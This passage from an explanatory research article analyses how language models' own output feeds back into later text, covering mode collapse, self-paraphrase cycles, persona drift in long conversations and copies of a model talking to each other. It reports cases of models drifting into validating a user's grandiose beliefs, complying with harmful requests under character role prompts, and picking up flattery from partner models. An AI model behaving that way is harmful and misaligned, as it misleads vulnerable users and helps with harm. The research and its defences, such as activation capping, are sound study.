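2. Prepare one version without any earlier attempt, one with a single wrong attempt but no correction, and one with both the attempt and its correction.
3. End all versions with the same words, such as "The answer is", and give them to a fresh, unaltered copy of the model.
4. Compare the probability of the wrong answer.

For the triangle problem, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

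| Earlier text | Probability of "48" |
|---|---|
| No earlier attempt | 0.90 |
| One wrong attempt | 0.96 |
| One wrong attempt and its correction | 0.93 |

In this example, writing the wrong answer makes it more likely to recur, and the correction undoes only half of that increase. The model would do better if the program deleted both the failed attempt and the correction. Even then, the wrong answer would still have a probability of 90%, so most of the problem lies in the prompt or in what the model has learned. Replacing the correction with a neutral sentence of the same length would show whether the correction's content matters.

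If the error spans a passage rather than a single token, it takes about 225 continuations per version to distinguish an error rate of 0.9 from one of 0.8 at three standard errors.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as the same error. A model asked for the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, may write a horse, then a fish, then a dolphin. The chance of repeating the horse falls after each correction, but the chance of a wrong emoji stays at 100% as long as the model writes an emoji. In this case, it makes more sense to measure how often the model writes that the emoji doesn't exist. The same applies to a broken tool, and perhaps to a fact the model can't recall, where a good correction would be to report the failure and stop.

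## Separating trained-in mode collapse from narrowing during generation

A model's answers can also be too similar from one chat to the next. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model several times for a story that begins "Without a goodbye," and in all three answers they print, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold.

Each answer came from a separate run that didn't have the others as input, so a feedback loop between these chats can't explain the shared opening. The prompt and the model's training must have made this opening likely in every run. This concentration on a few of the many acceptable answers is called mode collapse. But once a run has produced "Elara vanished", those words become part of its input and make a cold bed and a worried partner more likely. The text already written is therefore a second source of sameness within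 each run.

*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* also uses "mode collapse" for looping and gradual loss of diversity within a single answer. In this section, the term refers only to concentration across answers.

### Splitting the variety of an answer

Entropy measures variety. If the possible answers have probabilities p(i), their entropy in bits is −Σ p(i)·log₂ p(i), so ten equally likely answers have 3.32 bits. For an answer that consists of an opening O and a rest R, the total splits into two parts:

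H(O, R) = H(O) + Σ P(o)·H(R | o), with the sum running over all openings o

The first part is the variety of the openings. The second is the average variety that remains once the model has written one. Three simple cases show why the split matters (all figures in bits):

| Case | Opening | Rest, given the opening | Total | Rest, ignoring the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One opening, ten possible endings | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
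| Ten openings, each with one ending | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| One opening, one ending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two cases both produce ten different answers, but the earlier text removes variety only in the second. The amount removed is the last column minus the second column, which is 0 bits in the first case, 3.32 bits in the second, and 0 bits in the third, where there was no variety to remove. Answers can therefore vary greatly even when each one narrows strongly as it is generated, as long as the runs start differently.

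Very short answers isolate trained-in mode collapse, because the model has written almost nothing that could have influenced its choice. In an example from *SimpleStrat*, a model playing rock paper scissors chooses "rock" 99 times out of 100. The entropy of that choice is less than 0.1 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if the model chose evenly among the three options.

For longer answers, a small sample can make variety appear to narrow. If 100 answers have 50 different openings, there are only two answers per opening on average, so the measured variety after an opening can hardly exceed 1 bit, even if the model could continue in a thousand ways. An analyst can avoid this by generating many continuations from each of a few openings.

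### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured variety token by token with the branching factor:

B = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the whole answer, calculated with natural logarithms, and N is its length in tokens. A branching factor of 3 means that the model has as much choice, on average, as if it picked among three equally likely tokens at each step. If the opening and the ending in the table are one token each, both of the first two cases have a branching factor of √10, or 3.16. The average can't tell them apart, but the values at each position can, since they are 1 and 10 in the first case and 10 and 1 in the second.

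Yang and colleagues compared base models with aligned ones, which have also had instruction tuning and usually training on human preferences. They sampled 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, on tasks that included exam questions, news, stories and strings of random characters. The base models' branching factor was typically two to five times that of the aligned models. The gap was largest at the start of the answer, where the branching factor could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for an aligned one. Aligned models have therefore lost much of their variety before they write anything.

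In both kinds of model, the branching factor also fell along the response in most cases. This alone is weak evidence of a feedback loop, because a good predictor would also tend to become more certain as it reads a human author's text. If the statistics of a text stay the same throughout, the average entropy of the next token can't rise as the predictor sees more of the preceding text.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the earlier text matters by replacing the start of an answer with the same number of random tokens and letting the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote more, in both base and aligned models. In another test, an unexpected message about a failed plan also raised the branching factor. They conclude that models narrow their own output as they write, while alignment determines how narrow it is at the start.

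The experiment shows that earlier text affects later variety. But random tokens differ from the model's own writing in both coherence and source. A human-written passage of the same length would be a better control, because it could show whether a model's own text narrows the continuation more than other coherent text does.

The two sources of sameness can also act together. In another experiment, the base model Llama 3 70B wrote most of each answer, and a small aligned model supplied a single word whenever the base model was uncertain. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor dropped afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment mainly teaches a model to begin with words such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already write. Some of the drop may simply come from inserting words where the base model was most uncertain. Inserting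 words sampled from the base model at the same points would test this.

They also found that a reasoning model's accuracy fell substantially when they resampled its answers from the 25th or 200th token, which they attribute to the model's commitment to its earlier path. But if the sampling settings are the same, new continuations should be correct as often on average as the original ones. The drop may therefore come from a difference in the settings or in how they selected the original answers.

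### How training reduces variety

Some developers publish versions of a model from successive stages of training, so researchers can see when the variety disappears. In the table, "preference training" means direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the higher-rated one. Zhang and colleagues' diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity between answers.

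| Measurement | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of poems, Tulu 3 70B (Zhang and colleagues) | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| Branching factor on stories, an open training pipeline (Yang and colleagues) | 4.05 | 2.35 | 2.17 |

Instruction tuning had the larger effect in both, but this isn't a general rule. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, instruction tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for instruction tuning.

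Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to raters' preference for typical text. In 6,874 pairs of answers matched for prompt and correctness rating, raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The estimated weight of typicality, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

They then calculated what happens if training rewards typicality in this way. Among equally good answers, the ideal result of training is

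p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model. Suppose four equally good stories have base probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With γ = 3, they become 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%, and the entropy falls from 1.85 to 1.28 bits. The most typical story becomes more likely even though it is no better than the others, and this happens without any feedback during generation.

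The data support the direction of this effect more strongly than its size. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimates of α don't directly apply to it. Typical answers may also be clearer or better organised, and raters could reasonably value that even when the answers are equally correct.

### How alike different answers are

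Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey of such sameness, *Artificial Hivemind*. They sampled 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They then calculated the similarity of every pair of answers using embeddings, which represent meaning. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

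Different models can't have read one another's answers in this experiment, so their agreement must come from the request and from what their training has in common. How much of this agreement is mode collapse depends on what it is compared with. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed some of the original answers and confirmed that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.11. But answers to the same request that express different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the raw scores suggest.

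Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted metaphors about time by what they compare time to. The comparison was to a river in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 models and in 90.2% of 2,150 of the original answers. Nobody knows whether people would use rivers less often, because neither study has a usable set of human answers. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that faithfully reproduced human habits might use it just as often.

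Measuring mode collapse requires a reference, such as human answers or the base model's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' output can also be more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

The wording of the request matters too. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for less obvious metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled.

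### Asking for several answers at once

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers and their probabilities in a single response. In the Tulu model, this preserved about two thirds of the base model's diversity, while ordinary requests preserved about a quarter. Much of the trained-in sameness therefore depends on how the user asks.

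Unlike answers from separate chats, later answers in such a list can use the earlier ones as context. Text that the model has already written may then increase variety, because a list of five jokes rarely contains the same joke twice. Zhang and colleagues give a different explanation, that a request for a distribution has a different typical response from a request for one joke. Their human ratings of diversity, on a scale from 1 to 4, allow a partial comparison:

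| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

Asking for a plain list accounts for nearly all of the gain in variety for jokes, but most of the gain for poems and stories came only when the prompt also asked for probabilities. On questions with many correct answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had no consistent advantage over simply asking for all the answers. Blocking attention to the earlier items in a list would show directly how much of the variety depends on them.

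### When a model rewrites its own output

Some programs do feed a finished answer back as the next input. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. They used 1,000 English sentences and 300 paragraphs, and 400 Chinese sentences. In each round, the program generated ten candidates and passed on only the most probable one. The next request contained that text but no earlier version, so any pattern that persisted across rounds had to pass through the text.

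The paraphrases soon began to alternate between two versions. In one example, a parliamentary tactic "serves as a safeguard to prevent" something, then "acts as a protection to stop" it, then serves as a safeguard again. Wang and colleagues measured this with

τ = 1 − average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier

where the edit distance is 0 for identical texts and at most 1. On English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, but comparing all pairs of rounds rules this out. Versions from even rounds resembled one another, as did those from odd rounds, while neighbouring versions differed more.

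A fixed order of preference would be enough to produce the cycle that Wang and colleagues attribute to self-reinforcement. Suppose a model prefers wording A to B and B to C, and must always change the wording it receives. It will keep alternating between A and B, without either becoming more likely over time. If it must also avoid the version before that, it will cycle through A, B and C. Wang and colleagues found this kind of three-step cycle when they also gave the model the previous version.

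The attempts to break the cycle fit this explanation. The cycle persisted when four different models took turns, which suggests that the models share many preferences. Raising the temperature made the versions differ more but did not remove the cycle. Choosing one of the candidates at random weakened it, as one would expect if always taking the most probable wording helps to maintain it. Changing 5% of the text after each round lowered τ modestly, from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms and to 0.62 with swapped words. Feedback through the text keeps the cycle going, but the two wordings it settles on probably come from training.

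The instruction also determines whether the output settles. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) compared repeated paraphrasing with repeated negation in the same model. Paraphrases stayed in a stable region of meaning, which is compatible with Wang and colleagues' alternating wordings. Negations formed no stable cluster, so feedback doesn't always lead to convergence on one meaning. The negations could still have alternated between two very different statements, because Tacheny's definition of a cluster requires each text to resemble the one just before it and could miss such a cycle.

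When two copies of a model converse, each also responds to text the other generated. Ko and Geiping (2026) found in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that such conversations end in regions characteristic of the model. Model collapse, the degradation of models trained on earlier models' output, is a different process because it changes the weights. For example, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) retrained two models on their own text for five generations in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*.

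### Stock phrases and features

The studies of sameness above compare texts or token probabilities, so they don't identify a feature behind "Elara" or any other stock phrase. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 6,000 public-domain books and used sparse autoencoder features to examine how it represents narrative structure. But features associated with a story's structure don't necessarily cause its stock phrases.

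To test for causation, the analyst could ablate a feature just before the phrase and use similar features as controls. Cho and colleagues found that removing a single feature often has little effect, so the analyst may need to remove a group.

Even a large effect would show only that the features promote the phrase. If reading "Elara vanished" then activated different features, such as those for grief or an empty house, generation would narrow through the text, but not through a loop.

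### Diagnosing answers that are too similar

An analyst should first make sure that the samples are independent. If an application adds notes from earlier chats to the prompt, the model can read its own previous output, which makes a loop between chats possible. Reusing a random seed can also produce identical answers, and that repetition isn't evidence about the model's probabilities.

With independent samples, the most useful test is to change the opening:

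1. Generate about 200 answers to the same prompt and sort them by content.
2. Compare their variety with that of a reference, such as human answers.
3. Take the most common opening, some rarer ones the model wrote itself, and a few by human authors.
4. Give each opening to a fresh copy of the model and generate 100 continuations.

Suppose 90% of the stories in the first step are about a vanished partner. If the share falls to 10% when the openings are replaced, training mainly favours the usual opening, and that text then leads to the plot. If the share stays at 80%, the model reaches the same plot from many openings, so the preference comes mostly from the prompt or training. The replacement openings must leave the plot undecided, because one about a dying star would change the story even if the model strongly preferred vanished partners.

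## Explaining persona shifts in long conversations

Developers train chatbots to present the persona of a helpful assistant, but this persona can change during a long conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation about AI consciousness between a test user and Qwen 3 32B. The model began with qualifications such as "I am not aware in the way you are", but the user kept pushing back. By the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, the model was writing, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

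A feedback loop through the model's own replies is one of at least three possible explanations, which make different predictions:

- The model's own replies may push it further each turn. Replacing the earlier replies with neutral ones should then stop most of the shift, even if the user's messages stay the same.
- The user's messages may set the persona afresh each turn. A practical question should then bring the assistant back at once, whatever the model wrote before.
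- The instructions at the start may lose influence as the conversation grows. The shift should then occur on any topic, and repeating the instructions should reverse it.

### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that separates the default assistant from other characters. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded as follows:

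1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and wrote five system prompts for each. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation.
2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also answered them as itself, with a neutral system prompt or none.
3. Another model removed the answers that did not play the role.
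4. For each role, they averaged the middle layer's activations over all tokens of the remaining answers.
5. They subtracted the average of these role vectors from the average activation in the default answers.

The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its average activation onto that direction, and a high value means the reply resembles the default assistant.

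Lu and colleagues found a similar axis without the subtraction, by searching for the direction along which the role vectors differed most. Consultants and reviewers were at one end of it, and bards and ghosts were at the other. The order of the roles was nearly the same in all three models (correlations above 0.92), and the direction's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in the middle layer.

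Steering along the axis also changes the persona. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it normally identified itself as Qwen. It introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, when steered away from the assistant end. Stronger steering tended to produce mystical or theatrical prose.

### Which conversations shift the persona

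Lu and colleagues studied how the persona moves over time by using other models to simulate the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations of each of four kinds: coding, writing, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. In coding and writing, the models stayed within the assistant's normal range. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved steadily away from it with all three simulated users.

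The models had no system prompt in these conversations, so fading attention to opening instructions can't explain the shift. The shift also differed between topics, which counts against an explanation based only on conversation length.

Lu and colleagues then tested how well the user's latest message predicts the position of the next reply, using a regression on embeddings of 15,000 messages. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and edits tended to precede replies near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own processes, and requests for a particular authorial voice tended to precede replies far from it.

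The low figure for the change may look like evidence against the user's influence, but it is what one would expect if each message set the persona afresh. The change depends on the previous message as much as on the latest one. Suppose that messages explain 65% of the variance in position, that the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.55, and that everything else is independent noise. The latest message then explains

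0.65 × (1 − 0.55)² / (2 − 2 × 0.65 × 0.55) ≈ 0.10

of the variance in the change, which matches the measured value.

These results count against the simplest form of self-excitation, in which each reply pushes the next one further regardless of what the user writes. If that were happening, the same message would get very different replies early and late in a conversation, and the message alone would predict little about the reply.

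One of Lu and colleagues' case studies suggests the same thing. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the model's position moved far from the assistant end. It moved back as the user asked for practical explanations, although the earlier replies in character were still in the text. By the end, the model refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the runs, whereas it had complied with earlier harmful requests. But the recovery took several turns, and the model still complied in the other half of the runs, so the earlier text had kept some influence.

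### A loop through the user

The regression can't rule out a loop, because the user's messages depend partly on the model's replies. A user who receives an intimate reply is likely to answer more intimately. The latest message may then predict the model's next position partly because it reflects the model's previous position. The 53% to 77% figure also pools all four kinds of conversation, so some of it may come from the message revealing the topic.

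A simple calculation shows how much a responsive user can matter. Let a(t) be the distance of the model's reply from the assistant persona at turn t, and u(t) the strength with which the user's message invites such a shift:

a(t) = c·a(t−1) + b·u(t)

u(t) = e·a(t−1)

Here c is the direct influence of the model's previous reply, b is the influence of the user's message, and e is the user's response to the model. Substituting the second line into the first gives

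a(t) = (c + b·e)·a(t−1)

With invented values of c = 0.1, b = 0.8 and e = 0.9, the loop's gain (the total in brackets) is 0.82. If something shifts the persona by one unit, 0.82⁵, or 37%, of the shift remains five turns later. If the user doesn't respond to the model, e is 0 and almost none of the shift remains. A topic that adds one unit every turn would eventually move the persona by 1/(1 − 0.82) = 5.6 units with the responsive user and by 1.1 units with the unresponsive one. Most of the feedback passes through the user, so an analyst who studied only the model would measure c and conclude that there was hardly any feedback.

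A gain below 1 also means that the shift levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found this pattern in conversations of about ten turns. They measured how far a model's next-token probabilities differed from those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the user's original goal. The difference fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing. They then fitted

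D(t+1) − D(t) = α + β·D(t)

where D is the difference at a given turn. A negative β means that large differences tend to shrink, and the process settles at −α/β. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4, or 17.6 when the program restated the goal twice during the conversation.

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a restoring force. The slope is evidence against runaway growth but not against feedback, since a loop with a gain of 0.82 has a slope of −0.18. Values that fluctuate at random around a fixed level would also give a negative slope, of −1. Their measure can also miss a shift, because GPT-4.1 receives the same conversation as the model under test. If the conversation moves both models in the same way, the difference between them doesn't change.

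Training may be able to weaken the loop through the user. According to *Section 5*, Claude Mythos Preview did not mirror simulated users' distress or express stronger negative emotion as the conversation went on, whereas Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 expressed increasingly negative emotion.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the persona in place. Their method, activation capping, acts only when the activations move too far from the assistant end:

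h ← h − v · min(h·v − m, 0)

where h is the activation vector at one token in one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and m is the lowest permitted projection. If m is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

They set m at the 25th percentile of the projections in the answers used to build the axis, which was close to the default assistant's average projection. The cap was useful only when it acted on several layers at once. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each network.

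Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, so roughly three in ten prompts would still have produced them. It caused no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the threshold based on results from these same tests, so the method may do slightly worse on new ones.

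In the case studies, the same user messages were replayed with capping on. The discussion of consciousness stayed measured, and in another conversation, where the user was becoming increasingly isolated, the capped model suggested contact with other people. The users had originally written these messages in reply to a drifting model, so the messages strongly encouraged drift, but the capped model did not drift.

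This shows that the internal state matters, but not how it normally persists across turns, because capping, like other continuous steering, affected each reply both directly and by changing the earlier replies.

A position far from the assistant end doesn't by itself make the model's answers harmful. In a separate experiment on Qwen, Lu and colleagues gave the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The first reply's position correlated only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

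### Fading attention to the instructions

Many personas come from a system prompt rather than from training, and the third explanation is more plausible for these. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which two copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, so one might have to speak French and the other use a joyful tone. After the conversation, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the simulated user's latest message with a fixed test question, and scored the answer with a short program, for example one that detected its language.

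In 200 conversations with a copy of itself, the model gradually stopped following its own prompt, which Li and colleagues call instruction drift. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could infer only from that copy's messages.

The test question was the same in every round, so the latest message can't explain the decline. Something earlier in the conversation must have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the partner's messages, the model's own replies, and the conversation's length. Weaker attention to the instructions can't fully explain why the model adopted the other copy's style, because paying less attention to "reply in French" wouldn't by itself make a model's replies joyful.

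Li and colleagues then measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, this share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply between turns. If the model had spread its attention evenly over the growing text, the share would have fallen steadily with every token. They present the link between this drop and instruction drift as a hypothesis, because they had only observed that the two occur together and had measured them in models of different sizes.

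A method called split-softmax tests whether more attention to the system prompt helps. If the prompt receives a share π of the attention, the method raises π to the power of k, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This made the model follow its instructions for longer. For the same loss of general knowledge, split-softmax did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, although repetition worked better late in the conversation. The result shows that attention to the prompt affects how well the model follows it, but not that a loss of attention caused the decline, because extra attention could strengthen an instruction whatever had weakened it.

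Newer models still drift from assigned personas. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, and a panel of models rated the symptoms after every four turns. The table shows how much each kind of reminder reduced the rate of drift:

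| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| Two sentences that refer back to the persona | 22–27% |
| The complete persona prompt | 35–38% |
| New instructions on the behaviours that had drifted | 87% |

Repeating the complete prompt might not have solved the problem even if fading instructions were its only cause, because the program removed each reminder from the conversation after a single reply. A conversation had 14 replies and at most five reminders, so most replies had no reminder in view. A reminder could have helped those replies only through the reply it corrected or the friend's answer to that reply, which would be a small feedback loop working against drift.

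It is hard to infer causes from the 87%, because a monitor wrote these instructions from the same ratings that Leins and colleagues used to measure drift. The instructions therefore specified which items the model should change. Leins and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models still described their persona correctly when asked but expressed it less and less in free conversation. This suggests the persona instructions remain available to the model but have less effect on what it writes.

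### Conversations between copies of a model

When two copies of one model talk to each other, each acts as the other's user, so both sides of the conversation have the same tendencies. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes 200 such conversations, each 30 turns long. The copies received only a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, they soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then expressed effusive gratitude, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, with Sanskrit words, emojis or empty space in place of sentences. The average transcript contained the word "consciousness" 96 times and "eternal" 54 times.

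Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it emerged without intentional training. The model can also reach this state without small talk between two copies. It did so within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which an auditor gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

Some of the most striking numbers probably reflect a different loop. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis, about nine tenths of the roughly 3,000 found across all 200 transcripts (an average of 15.0 per transcript). A long run of one emoji is more likely to be ordinary verbatim repetition than a further stage of a persona shift.

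The best-known explanation for the bliss state is Scott Alexander's, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* on Astral Codex Ten. As Ko and Geiping summarise it, each copy reflects back a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, and these small increases compound. If every message were 10% more spiritual than the one before, the level would double in about 7 messages and rise 17-fold in 30. In the equations above, such a partner has a high e. Raising e from 0.9 to 1.2 increases the gain from 0.82 to 1.06, so the shift grows until something else limits it.

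Anthropic also found that copies with the option to end the conversation did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. This fits gradual amplification, but it also fits a fixed sequence of topics, in which philosophy leads to gratitude and then to a farewell that can't end the conversation unless the copies have that option.

A direct test would measure a single step of the feedback loop by sending messages of varying intensity, say from 0 to 10, to a fresh copy of the model and having judges rate each reply on the same scale. If messages rated 2 get replies rated 3, and messages rated 8 get replies rated 8, the model amplifies weak tendencies and the intensity settles near 8. If replies are no more intense than the messages they answer, the explanation is wrong, at least for short contexts. No one seems to have made this measurement for the bliss state.

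Later models end up somewhere else. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of similar experiments in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures for 200 conversations per model:

| Model | Most notable end state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Exchanges of single emojis | about 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 57% |
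| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular discussion of being unable to stop | 55% |

The bliss state disappeared starting with the 4.5 generation, so feedback between two copies doesn't inevitably lead to it. Each model's training seems to determine where the conversation ends up. The set-up probably contributes too, because the program keeps the conversation going for 30 turns even if the copies have already said goodbye. Conversations between copies of Mythos Preview most often end with the copies accurately describing that situation.

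### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping studied whether such end states also exist in ordinary discussions, and whether one model can draw another towards its own. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model arguing for and the other against. Some debates were between two copies of the same model, and others were between different models. Their abstract mentions seven models, but the results table for same-model debates lists eight.

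Ko and Geiping made all their measurements on text embeddings of the replies, after subtracting the average for each topic, so the results describe what the models wrote and not which features were active. To show that each model has its own end region, they divided the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the most similar other model by the spread of its own final replies. The scores range from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and they take any value above 1 as a sign of separation.

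The score exceeds 1 by construction, however. The average squared distance between two groups equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of both groups, so

score = 1 + (spread of the other model + squared distance between centres) / own spread

Two models with identical distributions would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. How the debates developed is better evidence for separate regions. Replies from different models started close together and moved apart over the turns, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places. The pattern remained when neither side had an assigned position.

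When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Some of this may be because two replies from the same debate discuss the same points. The models also shifted by different amounts, measured on a scale where 0 means that a model ends where it would with a copy of itself and 1 means that it ends where its partner would with a copy of itself. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67.

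These values are probably too high. Random variation in a model's debate with itself affects both the starting point and the direction of measurement, so even a model that ignored its partner would get a positive score, and a more variable model would get a higher one. Using separate runs for the starting point and the direction would remove this bias.

The change in style is easier to interpret. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more often than any other model, and its partners did so more often than when they talked to copies of themselves. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering. A model can thus pick up a habit from its partner's text, as the Llama copies did in Li and colleagues' experiment.

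When the models discussed a topic without being assigned a side, their stated opinions settled at levels typical of each model instead of becoming more extreme.

### Directions that change their meaning

A measure such as the Assistant Axis is useful only if its direction represents the same thing at turn 15 as at turn 1. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, paired each question with each possible answer, and found a direction that separated true answers from false ones. They then inserted a conversation before the questions and checked whether the direction still separated them.

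Correct answers mostly lay further towards the "true" end than false ones for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but the order reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation. After a conversation in which the model claimed spiritual powers, false answers about chakras lay further towards the "true" end than correct ones. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to 0%.

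Scripts written by another model produced the same reversal, so Gemma didn't need to have generated the text itself. In a script where two AI systems argued over whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. A science fiction story on a similar subject had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is currently playing, which fits the idea that recent text sets the persona anew.

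The effect of steering can also reverse depending on the conversation. Steering along a related direction made the model answer "yes" more often in an empty context and after a conversation about consciousness, but "no" more often after the chakra conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues did not test the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues built from answers to single questions. A falling projection onto the axis late in a conversation could mean that the persona has changed, or that the model now represents the assistant along a different direction. In the capping case studies, pushing the activations back along the original axis still had the expected effect many turns in, which is some evidence against the second explanation. A stricter check would rebuild the axis from answers given after ten turns of conversation and compare it with the original. Without that check, an analyst should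 confirm every shift on the axis with ratings of the text.

### Replacing the model's earlier replies

The best way to separate the explanations would be to keep the user's messages, replace the model's earlier replies with neutral ones, and measure the next reply. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replacing all earlier replies in real conversations with a placeholder or with one-sentence summaries. Four models, including GPT-5.2, then answered the user's next message, and a judge compared these answers with ones based on the full text.

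Models often answered better with the summaries than with the full replies, and their answers were about 25% shorter. Quality fell only modestly with the placeholder, partly because 36.4% of the user's messages needed no earlier context. Huang and colleagues also found that models carried over errors and habits of style from earlier replies. In one conversation, a user asked for a different method of visualising data, and the model kept a setting from the old method. It wrote correct code when the earlier reply was left out.

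So earlier replies do influence later ones with the user's messages held fixed. Huang and colleagues measured quality, not persona, and in their main experiment the earlier replies came from the models in the original chats, not from the model under test. For persona shifts, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Collect conversations in which the persona clearly shifted, and cut each one just before a late reply.
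2. Prepare a version with the same user messages but neutral replies of similar length. The same model can write these with activation capping on.
3. Prepare another version with the original replies, but with a neutral question as the latest user message.
4. If there is a system prompt, prepare a third version that repeats it just before the next reply.
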